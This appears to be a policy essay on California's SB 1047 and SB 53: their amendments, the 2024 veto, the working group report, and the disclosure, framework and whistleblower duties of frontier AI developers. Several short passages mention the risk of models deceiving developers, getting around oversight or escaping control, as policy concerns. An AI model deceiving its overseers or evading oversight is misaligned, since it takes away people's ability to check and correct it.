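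Greenblatt was probably wrong to see no safety benefit, though. A company behind the frontier could no longer qualify by comparison with other models, so it had to test its own, and might have found a specialised skill that the benchmarks missed or a mistake in the leader's tests. This benefit would have been tiny for a model far behind the frontier but larger for one only a few months behind.

### What Anthropic asked for

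On 23 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill only if the legislature changed it substantially. Anthropic (2024) objected above all to "pre-harm enforcement", under which the state could sue a developer for large penalties because its safety plan fell short of reasonable assurance, even if nothing had gone wrong.

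The company had spent months writing its own plan of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the plan to a product. It argued from this experience that state officials who had never built a frontier model could easily be wrong about which precautions work, and that companies would then have to follow bad rules. It wanted the Frontier Model Division abolished for the same reason.

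In a letter, Anthropic proposed that the state require each developer to publish a plan but not judge its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or carry out a plan, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would be a factor in deciding whether the developer had exercised reasonable care. The letter also explained why a developer should share the blame for a customer's crime. Courts would not hold a laptop maker responsible for an attack that a terrorist planned on its laptop, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to avoid destructive behaviour, so it has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

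The proposal would have put little burden on Anthropic, which already had a published plan. It also relied heavily on liability, which deters a company only if it believes a catastrophe is likely enough to worry about. The letter presented this as an advantage because people who doubted the risks could choose not to guard against them, "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would also harm other people.

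### The August amendments

The Appropriations Committee approved an amended bill on 15 August by 11 votes to 3. Mowshowitz, in his *Guide to SB 1047*, credited Anthropic with many of the changes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the reasons for them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division because critics worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Its main remaining duties went to the state's existing Government Operations Agency, which would update the compute thresholds, issue safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors. The bill kept the Board of Frontier Models to oversee this work and expanded it from five members to nine, with seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

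Without the Division, developers no longer had a regulator to send their documents to, so the amended bill made them publish their safety and security protocols and audit reports. They could redact these to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, but the attorney general could ask for the full versions. Anthropic had proposed publishing the protocols and had asked Wiener to remove the references to perjury, which he did.

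Earlier versions of the bill also required developers to specify their tests before training. Anthropic objected that a training run can last several months and that a company can't list every later test in advance, so the August text required developers to record their tests before release.

Wiener did not accept every proposed change. Cloud providers still had to check the identity of customers buying enough compute to train a covered model, annual audits remained, and developers still had 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days Anthropic had requested. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this. He still worried about the audits, which would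 have to check compliance with the whole bill, including its language on reasonable care. A private firm might therefore end up judging, before anything had gone wrong, whether a developer had been careful enough.

Other critics were less satisfied. Ball wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the Frontier Model Division survived "in all but name", because the board's guidelines would probably become de facto rules. His worry was reasonable. The bill only required developers to consider the guidelines, but a court might well have started with them when deciding what a careful developer would have done. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, welcomed the public reporting and whistleblower protections but still opposed the bill, mainly because they thought the science of testing AI models was too immature to support such a restrictive law.

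### What separates reasonable assurance from reasonable care

Reasonable assurance concerns how much confidence the evidence justifies, while reasonable care concerns whether the defendant acted as carefully as a sensible person would have in the same position. Calvin explained that Wiener chose reasonable care because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. It is also the most common standard in the law of accidental injury, so courts have long experience applying it.

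Suppose a company spends three months trying to get a new model to attack a simulated power grid. The model gets most of the way and then fails, and the testers can't tell whether a better method would have taken it further. Under the June text, the company has a problem however hard its testers worked, because their results don't justify confidence that the risk is acceptable. Under the August text, it has to ask whether a careful developer would release the model at that point with the same safeguards, and a court might decide that one would.

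The final bill listed four things for a court to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. None of these was conclusive, so a court could find a developer careless even if its rivals had done less.

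Mowshowitz called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard" and said that nobody would have to prove anything. That is roughly right in a lawsuit, where the attorney general would have to show that the developer had been careless. However, the bill also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and that ban was not worded in terms of care. Under a literal reading, a developer could take every sensible precaution, misjudge the risk and still break the law.

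The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which suggests a court would look at what the developer knew or should have known. If so, the ban and the duty of care would usually produce the same result.

### What the final bill required

The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept several duties that applied before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care and a procedure for testing the model and versions derived from it.

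Before making the model available to others, or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The developer had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to make sure investigators could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, to the model.

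A developer that found its model capable of critical harm could still release it if safeguards reduced the risk enough. It could not release the model, or use it beyond those excepted purposes, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

That ban also covered use inside the company. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had noted that the July version restricted only commercial or public use, leaving it unclear how the rule applied to companies that ran their models in-house. Under the final wording, a developer that used a dangerous model only for its own research or software would have had to meet the same test as one that sold it.

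The final bill required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would report on the developer's steps to comply, any violations, and its internal controls, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the report. Unlike the June version, the final bill did not make release depend on an auditor's certificate.

A senior executive also had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general. The introduced bill had required a similar certificate, but only from developers without a positive safety determination. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's first release or use beyond training and testing. The executive still had to assess the remaining risk, and now also had to describe how he or she had checked that the company was complying.

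The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a court to order the developer to stop. The court could impose a fine only if the violation caused death, injury or property damage, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% after that. A developer that had spent $100 million on compute could therefore be fined up to $10 million for a first violation. The developer could also owe damages.

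### Did developers still have to show that a model was safe?

The protocol, the test records and the signed statement would together have made a weaker form of safety case, containing much of the same material: the precautions, the evidence and an estimate of what might still go wrong. The executive would have certified compliance with all of the developer's safety duties, including the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, and so would have implied that the model posed no such risk.

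However, nobody outside the company had to accept that claim before release, and the developer did not have to set out an argument for it. The attorney general could receive the statement a month after the public started using the model. The original determination had the same weakness.

The final bill required less certainty from developers than the February version, but it exempted none of the models it covered. Even a company well behind the frontier would have had to test its model, publish its safety plan and pay an auditor to check its compliance every year.

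## Why did Newsom veto SB 1047, and why did disclosure take its place?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a month after the legislature passed it. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of the danger they posed. The same day, he asked three experts to help the state find a better approach. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended starting with disclosure, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around that recommendation. For part of that summer, the bill also included a requirement for independent audits, but legislators removed it before Newsom signed the bill.

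### The veto message

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties. He rejected the Chamber of Commerce's argument that AI safety was a federal matter, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". But he objected to how the bill chose its targets and to its disregard for how people use a model, and he doubted that it could keep up with the technology or had enough evidence behind it.

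Newsom's best argument was about which models the bill targeted. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design AI system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 1047 would not have covered a system like that, and the state could not have closed the gap by regulation. Under the text that the California Legislature sent to Newsom, a state agency could change the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million cost threshold moved only with inflation, so a cheaper model would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was.

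But a law's failure to cover small models is a poor reason to leave large ones unregulated, since a second rule could cover the small ones. SB 1047 did reach some specialised models. Developers of covered models would have had to consider the risks of fine-tuned versions, and anyone who spent more than $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties. Employees of a covered company could also have warned the state about any dangerous model, covered or not. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also relies on size thresholds, so if such thresholds give false security, SB 53 has the same problem.

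Newsom also complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". The duties did not depend on how a model was used, but they fell mainly on the company that trained it, so a business that used the model to sort invoices would have had no duties. Sensitive data and critical decisions matter for privacy and discrimination, but SB 1047 was about weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own. Those dangers don't require a high-risk setting, since someone looking for help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home. Where the setting does affect them, the final bill made some allowance for it by letting developers count their safeguards when they tested a model. The remaining objection is cost, since the developer of a harmless model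 would still have paid for a protocol and a yearly audit.

His call for adaptability is harder to understand, because SB 1047 provided for yearly updates to its compute thresholds by regulation, while SB 53 leaves any change to the legislature. SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, whose work Newsom praised in the same message.

Finally, Newsom wrote that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he presumably meant a data-based account of what models can do and how fast that is changing. SB 1047 rested on little such analysis, and its findings said only that future AI "may also have the potential" to help create new threats. But the bill would have produced a good deal of evidence through test records, audit reports and notices of safety incidents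 within 72 hours.

### Who had lined up on each side

The bill's co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy advocacy group. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener, Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Amodei's guarded letter in August had brought Anthropic closer to backing the bill than any other leading AI company.

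The opposition was much larger. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered against the bill, including many in Silicon Valley. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, named OpenAI among the opponents. The Chamber of Commerce had argued that small companies can build risky models too, so regulation should depend on the model's risk and not the developer's size. Newsom's main objection was similar.

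Eight members of Congress from California, including Lofgren and Eshoo, also opposed the bill. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) described their intervention in a state bill as unusual. The members' concern that the science of testing was immature resembles Newsom's demand for an empirical basis. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, also lobbied against the bill, and Newsom then chose her to help lead the group that would advise on what came next, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

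### The working group and its evidence

Li led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its dangers, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. The group took no position on any bill.

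Newsom had asked for a science-based analysis of where frontier models were heading. The group could not offer a single forecast, because experts disagreed about whether abilities would advance slowly or extremely fast. It argued that good policy does not have to wait for observed harm. It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. It said legislators could also learn from simulations, from tests that try to make a model misbehave and from the history of other industries. The group favoured rules that would produce more evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting.

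Some evidence had emerged since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The group used tobacco and oil as historical cases. By the 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking was linked to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own studies found the same link, but the companies funded public statements that stressed doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming accurately while the company described such projections as speculative. The group concluded from these cases that companies often know the most about a product's risks and may have reasons to keep quiet.

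Several commenters found the comparison with tobacco companies unfair, since AI companies already publish safety frameworks and test results. The group replied that it did not mean to suggest the two industries had the same motives. The tobacco case shows that voluntary openness can fail when candour becomes expensive, and that the public may not find out for decades, though it is not evidence that AI companies are hiding anything.

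### "Trust but verify"

The group described its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that governments should use what developers know about their own models, but outsiders should be able to check developers' claims.

Disclosure came first because outsiders knew so little. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave major developers an average score of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about the measures they took against those risks. The group wanted most disclosures to be public because journalists, academics and campaigners often notice harms before government does. It expected modest costs, since companies already produce much of this information internally. It also advised keeping the requirements factual, because American courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information.

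The group said that openness about safety cases would show how developers justify their decisions. SB 53's sponsors later cited that remark as the basis for one of the bill's provisions, according to a Senate floor analysis. But a company can publish a safety case only if it has written one, and the group did not recommend that the state require companies to write them.

A developer can disclose only what it has found out, so the group called outside assessment "essential". It noted that thousands of people were willing to test models and would bring different backgrounds and fewer commercial ties than a company's own staff or contractors. Many developers' terms of service banned such research, so the group proposed a legal safe harbour to protect people who test models in the public interest from lawsuits and account bans. Commenters warned that the field had few agreed standards and too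 few experienced evaluators. The group endorsed independent verification in principle but did not specify a compulsory annual audit like SB 1047's.

The group identified a gap in existing whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal acts. An employee who reports that their company released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not be protected, because the breach might not be illegal. The group suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of risks. It left open whether to cover contractors, which would improve accountability but cost companies more.

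Incident reporting was meant to catch harms that testing misses. The group looked to aviation's confidential system for reporting hazards and the federal system for reporting reactions to vaccines. It recommended that California start with a short, tightly defined list of harms and widen it later, because other systems had been overwhelmed by trivial reports. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The group also warned that companies often under-report even when the law requires reporting, and that a state needs staff to read the reports.

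### SB 53 grows, then shrinks

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, five months before the final report. Its early version took from SB 1047 the protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and startups. MultiState recalled some disappointment among safety advocates that Wiener had left out reporting and audits. The bill was uncontroversial in this form, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May.

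On 9 July Wiener announced a much larger version of his bill in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, where he credited the working group. The US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from enacting AI regulations. Under the July text, a developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish its safety protocol, publish the results of its risk assessments when it released a model, and report serious incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. On social media, Wiener described the difference from SB 1047 as "No liability," since the bill gave the state no power to sue a developer for the harm its model caused.

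The bill was strongest later in July, when it went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Legislators amended it on 29 August and 5 September.

| Provision | Before the late amendments | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue that triggers the heaviest duties | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
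| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | The attorney general makes them by regulation | The Department of Technology recommends, the legislature decides |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
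| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |

Only the lower casualty figure made the bill stricter. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, had told Wiener at a hearing that the figure of 100 "seems like a lot".

Nobody has publicly claimed responsibility for the other changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", without saying whose. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic gave technical help and that Wiener negotiated with TechNet, a technology trade association. When the newspaper asked who had wanted each edit,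 Wiener's staff said they could not answer, and Wiener said he could not remember many of the details.

In a joint letter, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for requiring less detail in the safety frameworks and accepting summaries in the transparency reports, so they had probably sought those changes. They thought even the $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They are less likely to have asked for the higher revenue threshold, because they objected to any rule based on the developer's size. The letter doesn't show who wanted the audits removed.

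The cut in the penalty matters, but it is more useful to compare the fine with a company's revenue than with a death toll. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The San Francisco Public Press divided $1 million by 50 deaths to get $20,000 a life. But the fine is for breaking the law's own rules, such as failing to publish a framework or to follow it, and victims could still sue under ordinary law.

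The loss of protection for contractors affects the outsiders most likely to find problems. The committee noted that third-party auditors and red-teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave) would not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that critics had sought stronger safeguards than the law kept. The working group had left the question of contractors open, so this cut did not contradict its advice. Removing the audits fits much less well with "trust but verify". Under SB 53, large developers must still disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they can comply by reporting that they used none.

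Newsom's veto message does not explain this pattern. He had criticised SB 1047 for its size threshold and for not taking into account how a model is used, and SB 53 shares both features. SB 53 left out SB 1047's audits, oversight board, large fines and ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, none of which he had singled out for criticism. His office took part in the 2025 negotiations, so he may have had objections that the message left out. The working group's report explains why SB 53 requires disclosure, but not why it requires so little else. MultiState had found the group's principles surprisingly close to the final version of SB 1047.

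SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, since developers must publish and follow a safety plan but the state does not judge its contents. SB 53 leaves out Anthropic's idea that the quality of the plan should count in court after a catastrophe.

### Where the companies stood in 2025

Anthropic was the only major AI developer to support SB 53 publicly. In its letter to the legislature, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It also argued that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, which already published safety policies, would each be tempted to cut back as the race intensified, and that a law would hold them all to the same standard. The argument is sound, and it suited Anthropic, since the bill would formalise what the company already did.

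OpenAI did not support the bill. It wrote to Newsom that the state should treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The final text partly met this request by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules at least as strict as its own. OpenAI later changed its position and asked California in August 2026 to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Google took no public position. Meta launched a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to resist AI regulation.

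Among the trade associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance opposed SB 53 outright. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. In a joint letter, these three quoted the working group report's warning about thresholds based on a developer's size, and argued that SB 53 left out small companies with dangerous models while burdening large, responsible ones. They represented the report accurately, but acting on its warning would have meant regulating more companies.

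Their argument from the report was weaker on secrecy. They objected to sending the state summaries of internal risk assessments every three months, citing the group's advice to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully. That advice was about making flaws public before anyone could fix them, whereas the summaries were confidential. The group had also said elsewhere that companies could give sensitive commercial information to a government at little risk if the government kept it secure.

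Both houses passed the final text of SB 53 in mid-September 2025. The Senate, which had passed a narrower version unanimously in May, voted 29 to 8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

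## What does California's SB 53 require developers to publish?

SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a short report when it releases the model. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise the risk assessments they carried out on each new model. They send the state confidential summaries about models they use internally. The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects some employees who report dangers. It doesn't set a safety level that models must reach, and it lets developers choose most of what goes into their frameworks.

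SB 53's official title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It places the publishing duties in California's Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757.10, and the whistleblower rules in the Labor Code, according to the full text on AGORA.

### Who has to do what

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The ban on misleading statements and the whistleblower rules can therefore apply before it has a product to sell. If it also meets the $500 million revenue test, it is a large frontier developer and has additional obligations.

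| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| New or substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report with basic facts | Include summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Models in use inside the company | No duty | Send the state summaries of any risk assessments |
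| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the state | No extra duty |
| Statements | Make no materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Make none about whether the company follows its framework |
| Whistleblowers | Don't silence or punish protected employees, and tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |

Smaller developers have light duties that are hard to enforce. The civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that released a frontier model without a transparency report would break the law without risking that penalty.

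Outsiders may not know which companies have these duties, because developers don't have to publish how much compute they used. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. Any other company above the threshold had the same duties, whether or not it had disclosed its compute use. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, it must consider whether outsiders could verify who meets them.

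### Which dangers count

Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Acts without oversight count only if they are cyberattacks or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. The risk can come from a model that the developer is training or storing, as well as from one in use.

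The condition about human oversight leaves a large gap because, as LawAI points out, the definition doesn't cover a cyberattack that a person directs, however large. If a criminal gang used a model to attack a payment network, directed it at every stage and caused $2 billion of damage, the definition wouldn't cover the attack. It does cover help with a weapon, even if a person is in charge throughout.

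An earlier draft of SB 53 covered two things that the final text does not. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the bill covered models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so developers would have had to consider a series of connected attacks even if each was too small to qualify alone.

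The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the risk from information a model outputs if the public can already find much the same information elsewhere, not counting what other foundation models (the law's term for general-purpose AI models) would tell them. A developer can therefore point to a chemistry textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. The definition also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

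### What a framework must cover

A frontier AI framework applies to all of a large developer's frontier models. It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which can have several tiers;
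3. applying mitigations, meaning measures that reduce the risk, based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well the mitigations work;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report;
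7. protecting the weights of unreleased models against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that it carries out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, so a developer that violates its own framework violates the law. But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. For example, the developer must explain its capability thresholds, which it sets itself. The fifth item is looser still, because a developer could probably satisfy it by explaining that it brings in outsiders only when it sees a need.

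The July draft required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments and whom they would notify after an incident, and when. The committee proposed that developers also state whether they could shut down a model under their control. The final text includes none of these requirements. Later drafters did add the words "comply with", which were missing from the committee's summary of the July version, although "implement" arguably already meant the same thing. Large developers therefore have a clear duty to keep the commitments they publish, but considerable freedom to word them vaguely.

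There is a case for this freedom in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law. Scott Singer, who led the writing of the report, was also one of the lead writers of the California working group's report. *Trust but Verify* argues that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices, and in return the state gets evidence for later rules. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still faces in implementing the law.

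In November 2026, California officials recommended that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to enact this proposal.

### Two frameworks that would both comply

Suppose two large developers write frameworks that cover the risk of a model carrying out a cyberattack by itself. The first promises to test its models "as appropriate", to apply safeguards in proportion to the risk, and to have senior managers review the results before release. The second promises that two outside security firms will each spend three weeks trying to get the model to break into a simulated corporate network. If the model succeeds in more than one attempt in ten, the company won't release it until its safeguards stop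 at least 95% of such attempts.

If both companies treat the other subjects the same way, they have described their approach to everything on the list. The first company has little legal exposure. If it tested a model for an afternoon, showed the results to its managers and released it, the attorney general would struggle to prove that a longer test was "appropriate". It would clearly break its framework only if it did no testing or skipped the managers' review.

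The second company takes a much greater risk. If one of the security firms drops out and the company releases the model on schedule after a clean report from the other, it has failed to comply with its framework and could face a civil penalty, even if the model is harmless. The company has also given any employee, journalist or rival a clear standard to check it against.

A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to write the vague kind of framework. The main legal risk is that a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a "compliant" document, and the attorney general could argue that a few empty phrases don't describe an approach. The law doesn't specify how much description is enough, so the outcome would be hard to predict. A vague framework also offers little help if someone is hurt and sues for negligence, because the company would need other records to show that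 it had been careful.

### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so an annual review can end with no changes. If the developer materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

The developer can weaken its promises as well as strengthen them. The second company in the example could drop the requirement for two security firms, as long as it published the change and a reason. The law sets no standard for the reason and doesn't require the state to approve it.

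The 30 days also leave a gap. Read literally, the law would let a company change its framework, release a model under the new rules the next day and publish those rules four weeks later. Until then, the public would judge the release against a framework the company had already abandoned. The attorney general could argue that the company must follow its published framework, which was still the old one at the time of release. This reading fits the law's purpose better, but the text doesn't settle the question.

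### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Releasing a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving outside testers access mainly to evaluate the model doesn't count as a release.

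For a smaller developer, the report is close to a product label. It must give:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework for that model, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. Either kind of developer can put this information in the system card or model card that AI companies already tend to publish with a new model.

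The duty to publish summaries depends on the developer's framework, so a developer whose framework calls for light testing of a certain kind of model has little to summarise. The framework also explains how the developer decides that a modification is substantial, which gives the developer some control over when it must publish a new report. Smaller developers don't have to write a framework, and the law doesn't define "substantially modified" for them.

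The July draft would have produced a more useful document. If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish why it went ahead, how it decided, and any limitations in the assessments it relied on. It would also have had to disclose how long outside testers had with the model before release and any limits on what they could tell the public or the government.

Those reasons would have been the closest thing in SB 53 to a safety case, because they would have connected the test results to the decision to release. Under the final text, a developer can report that its model gave some help with a dangerous task, list its safeguards and release the model without explaining why it thinks the safeguards are enough. The developer can also wait until the moment of release to publish the report, so outsiders may have no time to object.

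### Models that stay inside the company

A company does not need to publish a transparency report for a powerful model that it uses internally but has not released. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and reports to the office in writing.

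The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought these summaries were particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before a model is released. It cited the working group's warning that capable systems might learn to deceive their developers and get around oversight. A company that uses a model to write its own security software would face that danger even if no customer ever used the model.

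The summaries are confidential, though the July draft would have made the assessments public. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries under the state's public records law. There is a reasonable security argument for this, since a summary might describe a weakness the company hasn't fixed. But the office can do little with the information. The law expressly lets it share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. The office's annual public report covers incidents but not the summaries. LawAI adds that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

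### Redactions and false statements

Developers can redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as possible without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted documents. SB 53 has no such provision, though the attorney general could presumably demand them in an investigation or lawsuit.

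The Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the law should exempt sensitive information instead of requiring developers to justify redactions. That would have made compliance easier, but readers would have had no way to tell that anything was missing.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose or their efforts to manage those risks. For large developers, the ban also covers claims that they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. It could apply to a blog post or an executive's interview, because it isn't limited to the documents the law requires. The word "misleading" probably also covers some omissions, such as a summary that lists the tests a model passed but leaves out the one it failed.

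Late in the summer, legislators added an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose competent chemists try hard to get a model to help them make a nerve agent and get nothing useful, so the company announces that the model can't help anyone make one. If someone finds a way a year later, the exception would protect the company even though its announcement was wrong. If the press office had made the same announcement without asking the chemists, the company might still have been sincere, but it would find it hard to argue that the statement was reasonable.

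This rule makes it risky for companies to exaggerate their safety work. It does less to prevent vague claims, because a statement that a company "takes catastrophic risk seriously" is nearly impossible to prove false.

### Who can blow the whistle

Much of the law relies on companies' own accounts, and employees are often the only people who can tell whether those accounts are true. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer can't use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate, and it can't punish them for doing so.

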